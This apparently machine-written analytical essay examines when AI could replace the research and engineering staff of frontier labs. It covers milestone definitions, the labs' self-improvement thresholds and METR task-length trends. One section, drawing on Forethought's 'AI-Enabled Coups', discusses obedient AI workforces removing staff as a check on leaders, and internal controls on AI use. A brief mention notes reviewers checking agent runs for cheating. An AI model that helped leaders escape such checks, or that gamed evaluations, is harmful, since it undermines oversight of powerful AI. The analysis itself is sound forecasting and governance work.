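# Capability milestones at which AI could replace the research and engineering staff of frontier AI labs

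## What would it mean for a lab's leaders not to need their researchers and engineers?

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of what anyone can build. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI are the best-known examples. These labs now use their own products for part of their work. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, described AI systems as increasingly integral to the research pipeline at leading companies. Forecasters have named, and estimated dates for, a series of milestones between this partial automation and a lab whose research runs without people, including the "automated coder" and the "superhuman AI researcher".

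Most of this forecasting is about how fast AI will improve once AI does the improving, but the same milestones also affect who holds power inside a lab. A chief executive who needs hundreds of skilled people to get anything done has to keep them willing to do the work. If AI could replace them, the chief executive would have more freedom to act without their agreement.

### The work

Research and engineering staff use chips and data to build better models. Engineers write the code that spreads one training run across many thousands of chips, and they fix the run when hardware fails or the model stops learning. Researchers think of changes that might improve the next model, test them at small scale and decide which to include in the next large run. Training has two broad stages. In pre-training the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text, and in post-training the lab trains it to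 follow instructions and carry out tasks.

_Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, breaks a lab's research workflow into more than sixty tasks. Its title borrows the name of the US government's database of occupations. The tasks fall under six headings, which Envisioning's _O*NET for AI R&D_ gives as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. Much of the work is unglamorous. "Run" includes watching training runs to catch trouble early, keeping large clusters of chips working and in use, and preventing outages in the service that customers use. Other tasks, such as deciding whether to scale up a particular post-training recipe, require the judgment that people in the field call "research taste", which is the skill of choosing which experiments to run and drawing the right conclusions from them.

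Some of these jobs suit AI far better than others. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), argued that AI does best where it can check its own work easily and keep trying. Building internal tools comes close to meeting that condition. He thought most research does not, because either checking it takes an expensive experiment or someone needs taste to come up with the idea, set up the test or interpret the result. But his understanding was that much current progress comes from fairly uninteresting research, where very fast engineers with middling taste would accomplish a lot.

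Anthropic measured how much its own model, Claude, contributes to this work in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026). According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 research and development tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into a tree with 378 categories at the finest level. Claude then studied how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded the AI's part in it on Epoch's scale, which runs from no use of AI to full autonomy. For August, Claude "led" about 26% of the work, meaning that it did most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervised. It was at least a collaborator on more than 90% of the work and ran none of it autonomously.

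The 26% figure is tentative because the grader was a version of the system under study. An average share is also a poor guide to whether a lab could manage without people, because research tasks depend on one another. If AI could do 95% of the tasks but could not diagnose a failing training run, a lab with nobody left to do it would still have no new model.

### Compute, data and labor

Staff are one of several inputs to a lab's work. The largest by cost is compute, the capacity of the chips a lab owns or rents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* divides a developer's compute use into research, training and inference, which means running finished models. Labs use training compute for the large runs that produce a model and experiment compute for the many smaller runs that test ideas beforehand. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You estimated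 that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Labs also need data, including text, code and, increasingly, practice tasks on which a model learns by trial and error. Staff build many of those tasks, so data is partly a product of their labor.

More compute makes a model more capable, and so do better algorithms, as Barnett (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute noted. Forecasters combine the two in *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Suppose a lab triples the compute in its main training run and its researchers also find a method that gets the same result from half as much. Its effective compute has risen sixfold, with a factor of three from money and a factor of two from researchers and their experiments.

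*Uplift* is the factor by which AI speeds up people's work. With an uplift of 2, an engineer finishes in one week what used to take two weeks. The factor can fall below 1. *Beyond benchmarks*, from 80,000 Hours, cites a 2025 trial by METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities, in which AI slowed down experienced software developers.

It is tempting to read an uplift of 2 as a lab that progresses twice as fast, but that skips the chips. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, set out the dependence plainly. Researchers without compute cannot find out which of their ideas work, and compute without researchers has nothing worth running. One model he used, which he took from Greenblatt, is

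software progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

where L is research labor, human or AI, and C is the compute available for research. Double L while C stays fixed and progress speeds up by 2^0.55, or about 1.46. Quadruple L and the factor is about 2.1. To double the pace of progress from a doubling of labor, the lab must double its research compute as well. The exponents are a modeling choice, and other values would give other numbers. In any version of this form, though, progress falls to zero when L does. What matters for a lab without staff is whether AI could supply L by itself.

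### Why it matters that leaders need staff

Employees who object to an instruction can argue, refuse, tell someone outside the company or resign. One resignation rarely does a large company much harm, but many at once can halt its work, especially when the skills are scarce and rivals are hiring.

OpenAI came close to losing most of its staff in November 2023. On Friday the 17th, its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. By Monday, around 500 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated him (Engadget, *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns*, 2023). By the end of that day, 747 of 770 had signed (The Irish Times, *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt over Sam Altman’s ousting*, 2023). Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the four board members who had removed Altman, reportedly signed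 too (Mobile World Live, *OpenAI staff threaten mass exodus*). Several staff members posted "OpenAI is nothing without its people." OpenAI announced Altman's return later that week.

Twenty-three people had not signed. If the board had held out and the signatories had left, it would have kept the company's name and models but had almost nobody to work on them. No AI system in 2023 could have done their work. In that sense, the episode is a clear example of leaders needing their staff, and the staff knew they were needed.

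The OpenAI staff's threat to quit is weaker evidence than it looks for the power of staff alone. South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* noted that investors were also pressing for Altman's return. City AM's *OpenAI employees threaten mass exodus unless board resigns* reported that, by the signatories' account, Microsoft had offered every one of them a job. Few workforces have such an offer when they threaten to quit. Because the walkout never happened, nobody learned how OpenAI would have coped. The 770 also included people outside research and engineering.

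The staff used their leverage to support a chief executive against the board whose job was to oversee him. A lab's dependence on its staff constrains whoever the staff choose to oppose, and that may not be the person an outsider would most want constrained.

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, published by the research organization Forethought in April 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and the people who keep the economy running. This reliance distributes power, and ordinary people's reluctance to carry out illegal or unethical orders has been a crucial check throughout history. AI that could do these people's jobs and was controlled by one person or a small group would remove that check. The paper adds that many researchers at AI companies now need access to the strongest models for their work, so many people know what their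 company has. Once AI can develop AI, the company could do without those researchers, and perhaps only senior leaders would still have that access.

The argument depends on AI being able to do the work and lacking the reluctance of the people it replaces. Forethought did not take the second condition for granted. It expected pressure to build systems that follow the law and ethical norms as well as lab leaders' instructions, and it recommended rules to that effect. An AI workforce that refused unlawful orders would preserve some of the check that human staff provide. But Forethought worried that leaders have both the incentive and the authority to push for obedience, and that "correct" behavior is hard to specify when law, instructions and morality conflict.

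They had in mind systems that surpass top human experts across many fields, from strategy to public administration. A lab could stop depending on its own researchers well before such systems exist. Writing training code and choosing experiments is a small part of what governments and economies need people for, and AI companies are working hardest to automate that part.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

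"Not needed" can mean at least three things. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra distinguished them in "Six Milestones for AI Automation", a 2026 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, by asking what would happen to output if every human stopped working.

Nearly everything people do would produce no output if the people were removed. Cotra gives the example of farming. Tractors and harvesters have multiplied yields, and giving them up would probably cut production by well over 90%, yet without people the machines would sit idle and everyone would starve. Technology can therefore greatly increase output while the work still depends entirely on people, so the fact that AI makes a lab's engineers several times faster does not by itself mean that the lab is any closer to doing without them.

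*Adequacy* is the first point at which AI can make some progress alone, however slow. At a lab that had reached it, AI agents could keep restarting crashed runs and testing small changes after the last engineer left, and in a few years they would have a slightly better model. When Cotra wrote, she thought AI research had probably not reached this point, because agents left alone would get stuck and progress would stop within weeks. She was not sure, since tens of thousands of agents writing bad code might still make slow progress. Nobody is likely to notice when AI reaches adequacy, because no lab would hand over its research to AI that could only just manage it.

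A lab reaches *parity* when losing its AI would slow the work at least as much as losing all its people. For example, a lab has reached parity if switching off its agents would delay the next model more than sending every researcher home, even if the researchers still pick better experiments. In Redwood Research's restatement, losing the AI means falling back to the AI of 2020, and losing the people means losing everyone who can program or has done machine learning research, including a chief executive who can still debug a training run.

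*Supremacy* is the point at which people no longer add anything and may get in the way. In a lab that has reached it, researchers who overrule the agents' choice of the next experiment get no better results on average, and waiting for their approval delays the work by a day. Chess has already reached this point. A human with a computer can hold a draw against another computer by deferring to their own computer on every move.

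In symbols, let P(H, A) be a lab's rate of progress with human staff H and AI systems A, and write 0 for whichever the lab has lost (for A, that means going back to the AI of 2020). Then:

- adequacy: P(0, A) > 0
- parity: P(0, A) ≥ P(H, 0)
- supremacy: P(0, A) ≥ P(H, A)

Parity compares a lab without its staff to the same lab without its AI, but the actual lab has both. Suppose staff and AI together make 100 units of progress a year, AI alone would make 30, and staff alone would make 25. This lab has passed parity, but it would still lose 70% of its progress if its staff left.

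For that reason, some forecasters prefer to state directly how much progress a lab would lose without its staff. Cotra had earlier defined "full automation" of AI research as the point where firing all the technical staff of the leading company would slow its progress by less than 25%, a threshold she called arbitrary. Greenblatt's figure is about 5%. In the invented lab, AI alone would have to make more than 75 units to meet her standard and about 95 to meet his. The slowdown that leaders could accept depends on their situation as well as on the AI. A lab might accept a 70% slowdown for a while if it had a long lead, but it could not if its rivals were three months behind.

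## What exactly do the milestones say AI can do?

A milestone's name is a poor guide to where it falls between adequacy and supremacy. On a simple count, a "superhuman coder" would give a lab about 900 times the coding capacity required of an "automated coder", even though the two names sound interchangeable. The definitions also range in scope from coding alone to almost every job that people can do remotely. Several thresholds in the labs' own safety policies concern how fast AI is improving, so a lab could cross them without replacing any of its staff.

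### Coding

The superhuman coder (SC) is a milestone in *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which a leading AI company automates its own research. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which accompanied the scenario, summarizes the SC as AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading lab does, while being much faster and cheaper. Under the full definition, the lab could use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many agents (copies of the AI that work through tasks independently) as it has research engineers. Each agent would also, on average, finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the lab's best engineer. The time to finish a task includes any time the agent spends repairing its code.

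A lab with 500 research engineers would therefore have 15,000 agents, each doing in a day what takes its best engineer six working weeks.

Lifland and Jurkovic also describe a sequence of skills between the AI of early 2025 and an SC. At an early step, AI can finish month-long software projects 80% of the time if someone supplies clear instructions and automatic tests. It must then do the same in codebases of more than 500,000 lines, then from a vague description without tests, then across several interdependent projects, and then on the exact projects that leading labs pursue. The conditions on speed and cost come near the end of the sequence.

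The definition covers only programming. It leaves out coming up with experiments and deciding which matter most. Lifland and Jurkovic guessed that the first SC would have at least the research taste of a median researcher at a frontier lab, but an AI could qualify with much less. If a lab had no people and an SC with that little taste, it would have 15,000 agents but no good way to decide what they should build.

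The *AI Futures Model* (2025), which the AI Futures Project published after *AI 2027*, instead uses the automated coder (AC) as its main coding milestone. The main text describes an AC as able to replace a project's entire coding staff. According to a footnote, an AI meets this standard if a leading lab today would work as fast with the AI and no human coders as it would with its human coders and no AI. This is a much easier test than requiring that human coders add nothing once the lab has the AI.

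This is parity applied to coding. An AC satisfies P(0, A) ≥ P(H, 0), where P(H, A) again stands for progress with staff H and AI systems A, but counts only coding. The test does not involve P(H, A) itself, the rate of progress when the lab's coders use AI, as they all now do.

An AC may also use at most 5% of the lab's compute. Without such a limit, a system would qualify even if it needed all the lab's chips, leaving none for experiments.

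The factor of 900 comes from comparing the two tests. An AC has to match the lab's human coders, whereas an SC has to outnumber them 30 to one and work 30 times as fast as the best of them. Agents interfere with each other's work, so 900 times the capacity would not mean 900 times the useful output. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that the AC has the weaker efficiency requirement. A forecaster who expects an SC in 2030 therefore disagrees with one who expects an AC that year.

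### Research

The superhuman AI researcher (SAR) adds the ability to choose experiments, which a lab would still need after automating its coding. The same forecast describes a SAR as fully automating AI research and development and making all human researchers obsolete, though the definition in the footnote is again weaker. Under that definition, a SAR placed in a lab today would show as much research taste as an all-human research staff in which everyone was as skilled as the lab's top researcher. It may use 1% of the lab's compute for this, and it must also qualify as an AC using the AC's own 5% of compute. The group gave coding the larger budget because labs now devote more human labor to coding than to thinking up and selecting experiments.

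*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) describes SAR more plainly. A company has reached SAR when it would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI alone than have a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. If H* stands for that team, the condition is roughly P(0, A) ≥ P(H*, 0).

A SAR is compared with a team made up entirely of the world's best researchers, which no lab has, so in one respect the standard is higher than matching a lab's actual staff. But the team has to work without AI, which makes it much easier to beat. Its members would write all their own code, read their own logs and fix their own crashed runs, much as researchers did in 2020. A SAR could therefore beat this team and still do much worse than a lab's present staff do with AI.

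The definition of SAR has also changed. In the group's earlier work, a SAR had to match the lab's best researchers sped up 30 times and 30 times as numerous. By December 2025 it only had to match their productivity, so old and new SAR dates refer to different capabilities.

Ryan Greenblatt's milestone, AI R&D parity, is Cotra's parity applied to all of a lab's research and engineering. It depends on total progress, so AI can make up for weakness in one skill with strength in another. Suppose a lab's agents choose experiments rather badly but code and run them so fast that they complete twenty times as many. The lab could still reach AI R&D parity if it had the chips for all those experiments. The agents would not meet the December 2025 definition of a SAR, because it tests taste separately and extra coding speed cannot compensate. They might meet the looser November definition.

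In his Redwood Research post, Greenblatt distinguished parity from full automation, the milestone defined by a 5% slowdown, and described parity as "a bit weaker". His probabilities for reaching the two by the end of 2028 were close, at 30% and perhaps 26%, because he expected AI to move quickly from parity to full automation. Someone who expected the last few human skills to be hard to automate could accept both definitions and put the milestones years apart.

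The AI Futures Project also defines a milestone beyond the SAR, the superintelligent AI researcher, which exceeds the lab's top researcher by twice as much as the top researcher exceeds the median one. It is hard to see what human researchers would add to such a system, but this definition doesn't require that they add nothing either.

### Whole jobs

Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) would match or beat the leading human experts in nearly every kind of cognitive work, including the work of every researcher and engineer at a lab, along with its lawyers, accountants and managers. To make the idea testable, the AI Futures Project imagined the AI being introduced today with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. It would have to be able to automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States. There might not be enough chips to do them all at once, so the AI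 would only need to be able to do any 10% of these jobs with half of the country's AI compute.

The testable version of the milestone is easier to meet than the headline version. Frontier labs employ a few thousand researchers and engineers, a small fraction of the 5% of remote jobs that a TED-AI may fail at, so an AI could pass the test without being able to replace them. Greenblatt raised a similar concern in Redwood Research, writing that the test was perhaps weaker than its creators intended. He added the condition that an employer would prefer the AI to the top human expert for purely remote work in any reasonably important field of research and development.

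The drop-in remote worker is an older and less precisely defined milestone. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described it in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. The agent would join a company much like a new employee. It would go through onboarding, message colleagues, use the company's ordinary software, and could work independently for weeks to complete a large project. Aschenbrenner gave no figures for cost, speed or reliability, and did not say how good an employee the agent must match.

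The phrase "drop-in" also implies that the agent joins an existing company. A new hire at a lab gets tasks from a manager and corrections from people who know the code. An agent could fill that role very well while the lab still depended on the manager and the colleagues. The definition does not establish whether a company made up entirely of such agents could run itself.

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company was aiming for two milestones, an automated "research intern" and, later, a true automated AI researcher. The intern would use a lot of compute to speed up OpenAI's human researchers. The automated researcher would complete larger research projects on its own, which would meet something like adequacy for a single project. But neither man gave a test that an outsider could apply, such as what share of projects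 must succeed or how the results should compare with a human team's.

OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September 2026, lists building an automated researcher as part of a goal that also includes finding ways for people to stay in the loop as AI improves itself. This shows that OpenAI wants to keep people involved, but not whether they would still be necessary.

### The labs' own thresholds

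Frontier labs publish safety policies that describe the precautions they plan to take once their models reach particular capabilities. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each include thresholds for AI research in theirs. All three use some tests of whether AI can do the staff's work and others of how fast AI is improving.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has one of each, and meeting either is enough. The replacement test is whether Anthropic's models could fully substitute for all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic does not say whether the models must match the staff with or without their AI tools. The natural reading of "fully substitute" is that the models must do what the staff do now with those tools, which would be well beyond parity. It would still fall short of supremacy,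 since a company that could get the same work from people at a fifth of the price would have good reason to keep them.

Anthropic's speed test is whether AI capabilities are improving, or look set to improve, at twice the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and at twice the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three model generations. It must also be plausible that automating research or engineering, rather than adding staff or chips, accounts for much of the doubling, and that the trend would lead to further acceleration if it continued. Early in November 2026, the company told investors that it might soon meet this test.

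A footnote explains what doubling means. Suppose that in a normal year a lab triples both its training compute and the efficiency of its algorithms, so its effective compute rises ninefold. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, so effective compute rises 81-fold (9 × 9). If training compute still only triples, the algorithms must become 27 times as efficient, which is three years' worth of algorithmic progress in one.

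The researchers' own work must speed up by more than overall progress does, because they also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated that AI would have to multiply research labor by roughly four to nine to double overall progress, if labor and experiment compute matter about equally. Passing Anthropic's speed test would therefore take a very large increase in people's productivity, but it would not require AI to be able to replace any of them. A lab could pass if every researcher worked nine times as fast, even if its research would stop without them.

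AI could also take over much of the work without meeting the speed test. In July 2026 Anthropic considered a case in which AI tools make progress far faster than it would otherwise be, but the overall rate stays flat or falls because something else is slowing it down. The company decided that this would not count, because it wanted the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, a point it admitted had proven hard to pin down. For someone who wants to know whether a lab's leaders still need their staff, this case matters as much as one in which overall progress speeds up, and only the replacement test would detect it.

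Anthropic thinks that once any developer reaches the threshold, internal controls will likely have to stop employees, including the chief executive, from getting around the rules on how the company's AI may be used. This is one of Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following unilaterally.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the company's levels for "AI self-improvement". OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but still applied it to its new model that September in *Path to Astra*.

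A model reaches the lower level, High, when its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. The level therefore measures how much AI helps researchers who are still doing the work.

The upper level, Critical, is "fully automated AI R&D". OpenAI would recognize it by either of two signs. One is a superhuman research-scientist agent, which OpenAI does not define. The other is a generational improvement, such as the step from its model o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, with that pace kept up for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. If a model reached Critical, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

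OpenAI treats a fivefold speedup as a sign that research is fully automated. That inference is questionable, because the speedup could also come from people who use AI very well. OpenAI calls the speedup a lagging indicator, presumably because it expects that no lab could go that fast while it still had to wait for humans, but that prediction could turn out to be wrong.

*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique of the framework, argues that the speed test comes too late. It estimates that about three years of progress could accumulate before the test triggers (seven months at five times the 2024 pace would produce 35 months of progress). It also objects that OpenAI never defined a "generational improvement" or said how many months "several" is. These objections seem sound. A company that decides for itself which releases count as a new generation has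 a lot of room to decide whether it has reached Critical.

Google DeepMind distinguishes most clearly between AI that speeds up research and AI that replaces researchers. The April 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* has an "acceleration" level and an "automation" level for machine-learning research. A model reaches the acceleration level when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. The framework gives no figure for "substantially". A model reaches the automation level when it could take over all the work of any Google research team that tries to make AI more capable, at roughly the same cost. In October, the forecasting company FutureSearch (2026) noted that Google DeepMind listed its model Gemini 4 Argon as having reached neither level.

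Google DeepMind's automation level is stricter on cost than Anthropic's replacement test, which allows AI to cost five times as much as the staff it replaces. It may be looser on scope, because AI that can replace any one team may not be able to replace all of them at once. The lab might not have enough chips, and somebody would also have to decide which teams should exist and how to divide compute among them.

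Google DeepMind recommends stronger protection against theft for models at the automation level than for models at the acceleration level. It expects acceleration to come from systems of models built into a lab's workflows, so a thief who took only the model would get less from it. A model at the automation level could give anyone with enough compute a quick route to far more powerful AI. Acceleration can therefore depend much more than full automation on the organization around the model, including its people.

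Replacement is what changes a lab's dependence on people, but one practical reason to test for speed as well is that speed is easier to observe. Parity depends on how a lab would do without its staff and without its AI, and no lab is going to try either. Every lab can track how fast its models are improving, though working out how much of the change is due to AI takes some judgment.

### The definitions side by side

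The table sorts the definitions by what meeting them would show about a lab's need for staff. "None" means that a lab could meet the definition and still depend entirely on its staff.

| Milestone or threshold | Job covered | Comparison made | What it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Coding for AI research | 30 times as many agents as engineers, each 30 times as fast as the best engineer | Far beyond parity, for coding only |
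| Automated coder | Coding for AI research | AI alone against human coders without AI | Parity, for coding only |
| Superhuman AI researcher | All AI research and engineering | AI alone against top human researchers without AI | Parity, against a better team than any lab has |
| Greenblatt's AI R&D parity | All AI research and engineering | Firing everyone against going back to 2020's AI | Parity |
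| Cotra's and Greenblatt's full automation | All AI research and engineering | AI alone against people with AI; a slowdown of under 25% (Cotra) or about 5% (Greenblatt) | Between parity and supremacy |
| TED-AI | Virtually all cognitive work | AI against top experts; in the testable version, 95% of US remote jobs | At least parity in most jobs; the testable version could miss lab research |
| Drop-in remote worker | One remote job | AI against an employee of unstated skill | Adequacy for that job, inside a company that has other staff |
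| OpenAI's research intern | Assisting researchers | None stated | None |
| OpenAI's automated AI researcher | Larger research projects | None stated | Adequacy, for a project |
| Anthropic's replacement test | All its research scientists and engineers | AI at up to five times the cost against the whole staff | Beyond parity, short of supremacy |
| Anthropic's speed test | No job; pace of progress | Twice the fastest sustained earlier rate, plausibly because of AI | None |
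| OpenAI's High level | Assisting researchers | Researchers with AI against the same researchers in 2024 | None |
| OpenAI's Critical level, by agent | Research science | "Superhuman", undefined | Probably parity or more |
| OpenAI's Critical level, by speed | No job; pace of progress | Five times the 2024 pace for several months | None by itself |
| Google DeepMind's acceleration level | No job; pace of progress | Substantially faster than historical rates | None |
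| Google DeepMind's automation level | The work of any capabilities research team | AI against the team, at similar cost | Beyond parity, for one team at least |

No milestone in the table requires supremacy. The two versions of full automation and the labs' replacement tests come closest, because they compare AI alone with a lab's actual staff. Forecasters most often give dates for the AC and the SAR, which both compare AI alone with people who have no AI.

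### What a lab loses at parity

Suppose a lab's staff, working with AI, produce 100 units of progress a year. AI alone would produce 45, and the staff alone would produce 30. AI would outproduce the staff working without it, but replacing them would still cut the lab's progress by more than half.

The lab has passed parity because it would produce more with only its AI (45% of its current output) than with only its people (30%). If its leaders dismissed everyone, they would lose 55% of its output. If they switched off the AI instead, they would lose 70%. The two losses add up to 125% because people and AI are complements, as Cotra pointed out in Planned Obsolescence. Part of the output requires both, so losing either one eliminates it.

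The same lab meets some of the other definitions but not all of them. Suppose the world's best researchers, working there without AI, would produce 40 units. The lab then meets the November 2026 description of a SAR because its AI alone produces 45, even though it would lose 55% of its output by dismissing its own, less brilliant staff. If it made about 30 units a year before it had AI, its pace has more than tripled. That is enough for Anthropic's speed test, which requires a doubling, provided that AI is the likely cause, but not for OpenAI's, which requires a fivefold increase. The lab is far from full automation by either Cotra's standard or Greenblatt's.

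Parity does put a ceiling on the loss. Let s be the factor by which AI raises the lab's output, so that s = P(H, A) / P(H, 0). At parity, AI alone produces at least P(H, 0), and so

share of output lost without people ≤ 1 − 1/s

In the invented lab, s is 100/30, or about 3.3, so the ceiling on the loss is 70%. The actual loss is smaller because the lab's AI is somewhat better than parity requires. If AI made the lab ten times as productive, the ceiling would be 90%. The more AI helps the staff, the less we can infer from parity about what the lab would lose without them. A large speedup makes parity easier to reach, because people without AI produce so much less than people with it, but it also raises the output the lab could lose.

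How much the 55% figure matters to the leaders depends on what they compare the lab with. Without its staff, the lab would still progress 1.5 times as fast as it did before it had AI. But a rival that kept its staff and continued to produce 100 units a year would be a full year of progress ahead after about 22 months.

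## What do task-length trends say about when AI could do all of a lab's coding?

Forecasters who estimate when AI could do all of a lab's coding rely heavily on data from METR, a non-profit that tracks how long a task AI can complete. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes this trend as flawed but still the best individual piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate coding. To get a date from the trend, a forecaster has to know how fast the tasks are getting longer and how long they must get before AI could replace a lab's coders. METR has good data on the growth rate, but estimates of the required length are mostly guesswork.

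### How METR measures a time horizon

A *time horizon* is the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person rather than the AI, which is usually several times faster. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR applies it to new models.

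METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. Some tasks have no reliable times, so METR uses an expert's estimate. AI agents then attempt each task six times, generally with the same instructions and tools. A program scores the results, and reviewers check the runs for cheating.

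METR then fits a curve to each AI's results, in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. For a task of length t, the chance is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

At t = h the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The other number, β, sets how steeply success falls. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the horizon for any success rate p as

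horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For an 80% success rate, the bracket equals 1/4. METR estimated time horizons for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, of about 12 hours at 50% success and about 1 hour 10 minutes at 80%. These estimates imply a β of about 0.6, a gentle slope. On this curve, the model fails a fifth of the tasks that take a person a little over an hour and completes a third of those that take a full working week.

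An AI with an 80% success rate would fail again at much of what it failed the first time, rather than having an 80% chance at each task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 succeeded every time on a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The trend since 2019

The 2025 paper used 170 tasks and found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks and raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The estimated doubling time for the whole period stayed at 196 days. But the estimate for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the estimate for those released since 2024 was 89 days.

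Some of that acceleration came from the choice of tasks. On the new set, METR's estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, although neither model had changed. METR acknowledged that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks it uses. It had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis to account for errors in the human task times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This is expected because a mistake that makes every task look twice as long raises every model's horizon by the same factor and doesn't change the slope of the trend. The slope could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more capable people, which the reanalysis could not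 test.

### When models outgrow the tasks

METR can measure an AI's time horizon only if its task set includes enough tasks that the AI fails, and by early 2026 it was running out of them. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), the best models could reliably do all but perhaps a dozen. The 50% horizon then depends on a handful of very long tasks, and METR had only estimated how long most of those take. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. METR first estimated the model's horizon at 14.5 hours, then lowered it to about 12 after correcting a mistake in its fitting procedure.

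In May, METR estimated the 50% horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's next model, at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. It warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* had predicted in April that METR wouldn't be able to show that Mythos Preview was better than Opus 4.6, and the two models' intervals overlap almost completely. Such measurements still give a useful lower bound, but they can't rule out that the model is far more capable.

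METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had added much longer tasks and open-ended tasks that call for judgment, and models did worse on the open-ended ones. Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's September 2026 model, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Presumably the week is a 50% horizon, METR's usual headline figure.

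The new figure fits the old trend closely. If the horizon doubles every four months, 12 hours in February becomes 40 hours in September. A trend that holds up on a new set of tasks deserves more trust than one that depends on the last dozen tasks in an old set.

### From a horizon to a date

Let H₀ be the present horizon, H* the horizon that an automated coder would need, and T the doubling time in months. If T stays constant, then

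months to go = T × log₂(H*/H₀)

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, used to think an automated coder would need an 80% horizon of three years. In the group's update for the first quarter of 2026, he lowered this to one year because Opus 4.6 impressed him. He also revised his estimate of the horizon's present doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, while his colleague Eli Lifland estimated 4.5.

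A working year is about 2,000 hours, roughly 1,700 times Opus 4.6's 80% time horizon of 1 hour 10 minutes. Reaching a horizon that long would take 10.7 doublings. If each doubling takes four months, that is 43 months, which puts the date at September 2029. A horizon of three working years would take another 1.6 doublings, which moves the date to March 2030.

Repeating the calculation for GPT-6 Astra requires its 80% horizon. If the ratio between its 50% and 80% horizons is the same as for Opus 4.6, its 50% horizon of 40 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of about 3.9 hours, which is nine doublings short of a working year.

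| Starting point (80% horizon) | Doubling time | Reaches one working year | Reaches three working years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, February 2026, 1 hour 10 minutes | 4 months | September 2029 | March 2030 |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026, 1 hour 10 minutes | 7 months | May 2032 | April 2033 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026, about 3.9 hours | 3.6 months | May 2029 | November 2029 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026, about 3.9 hours | 4 months | September 2029 | March 2030 |

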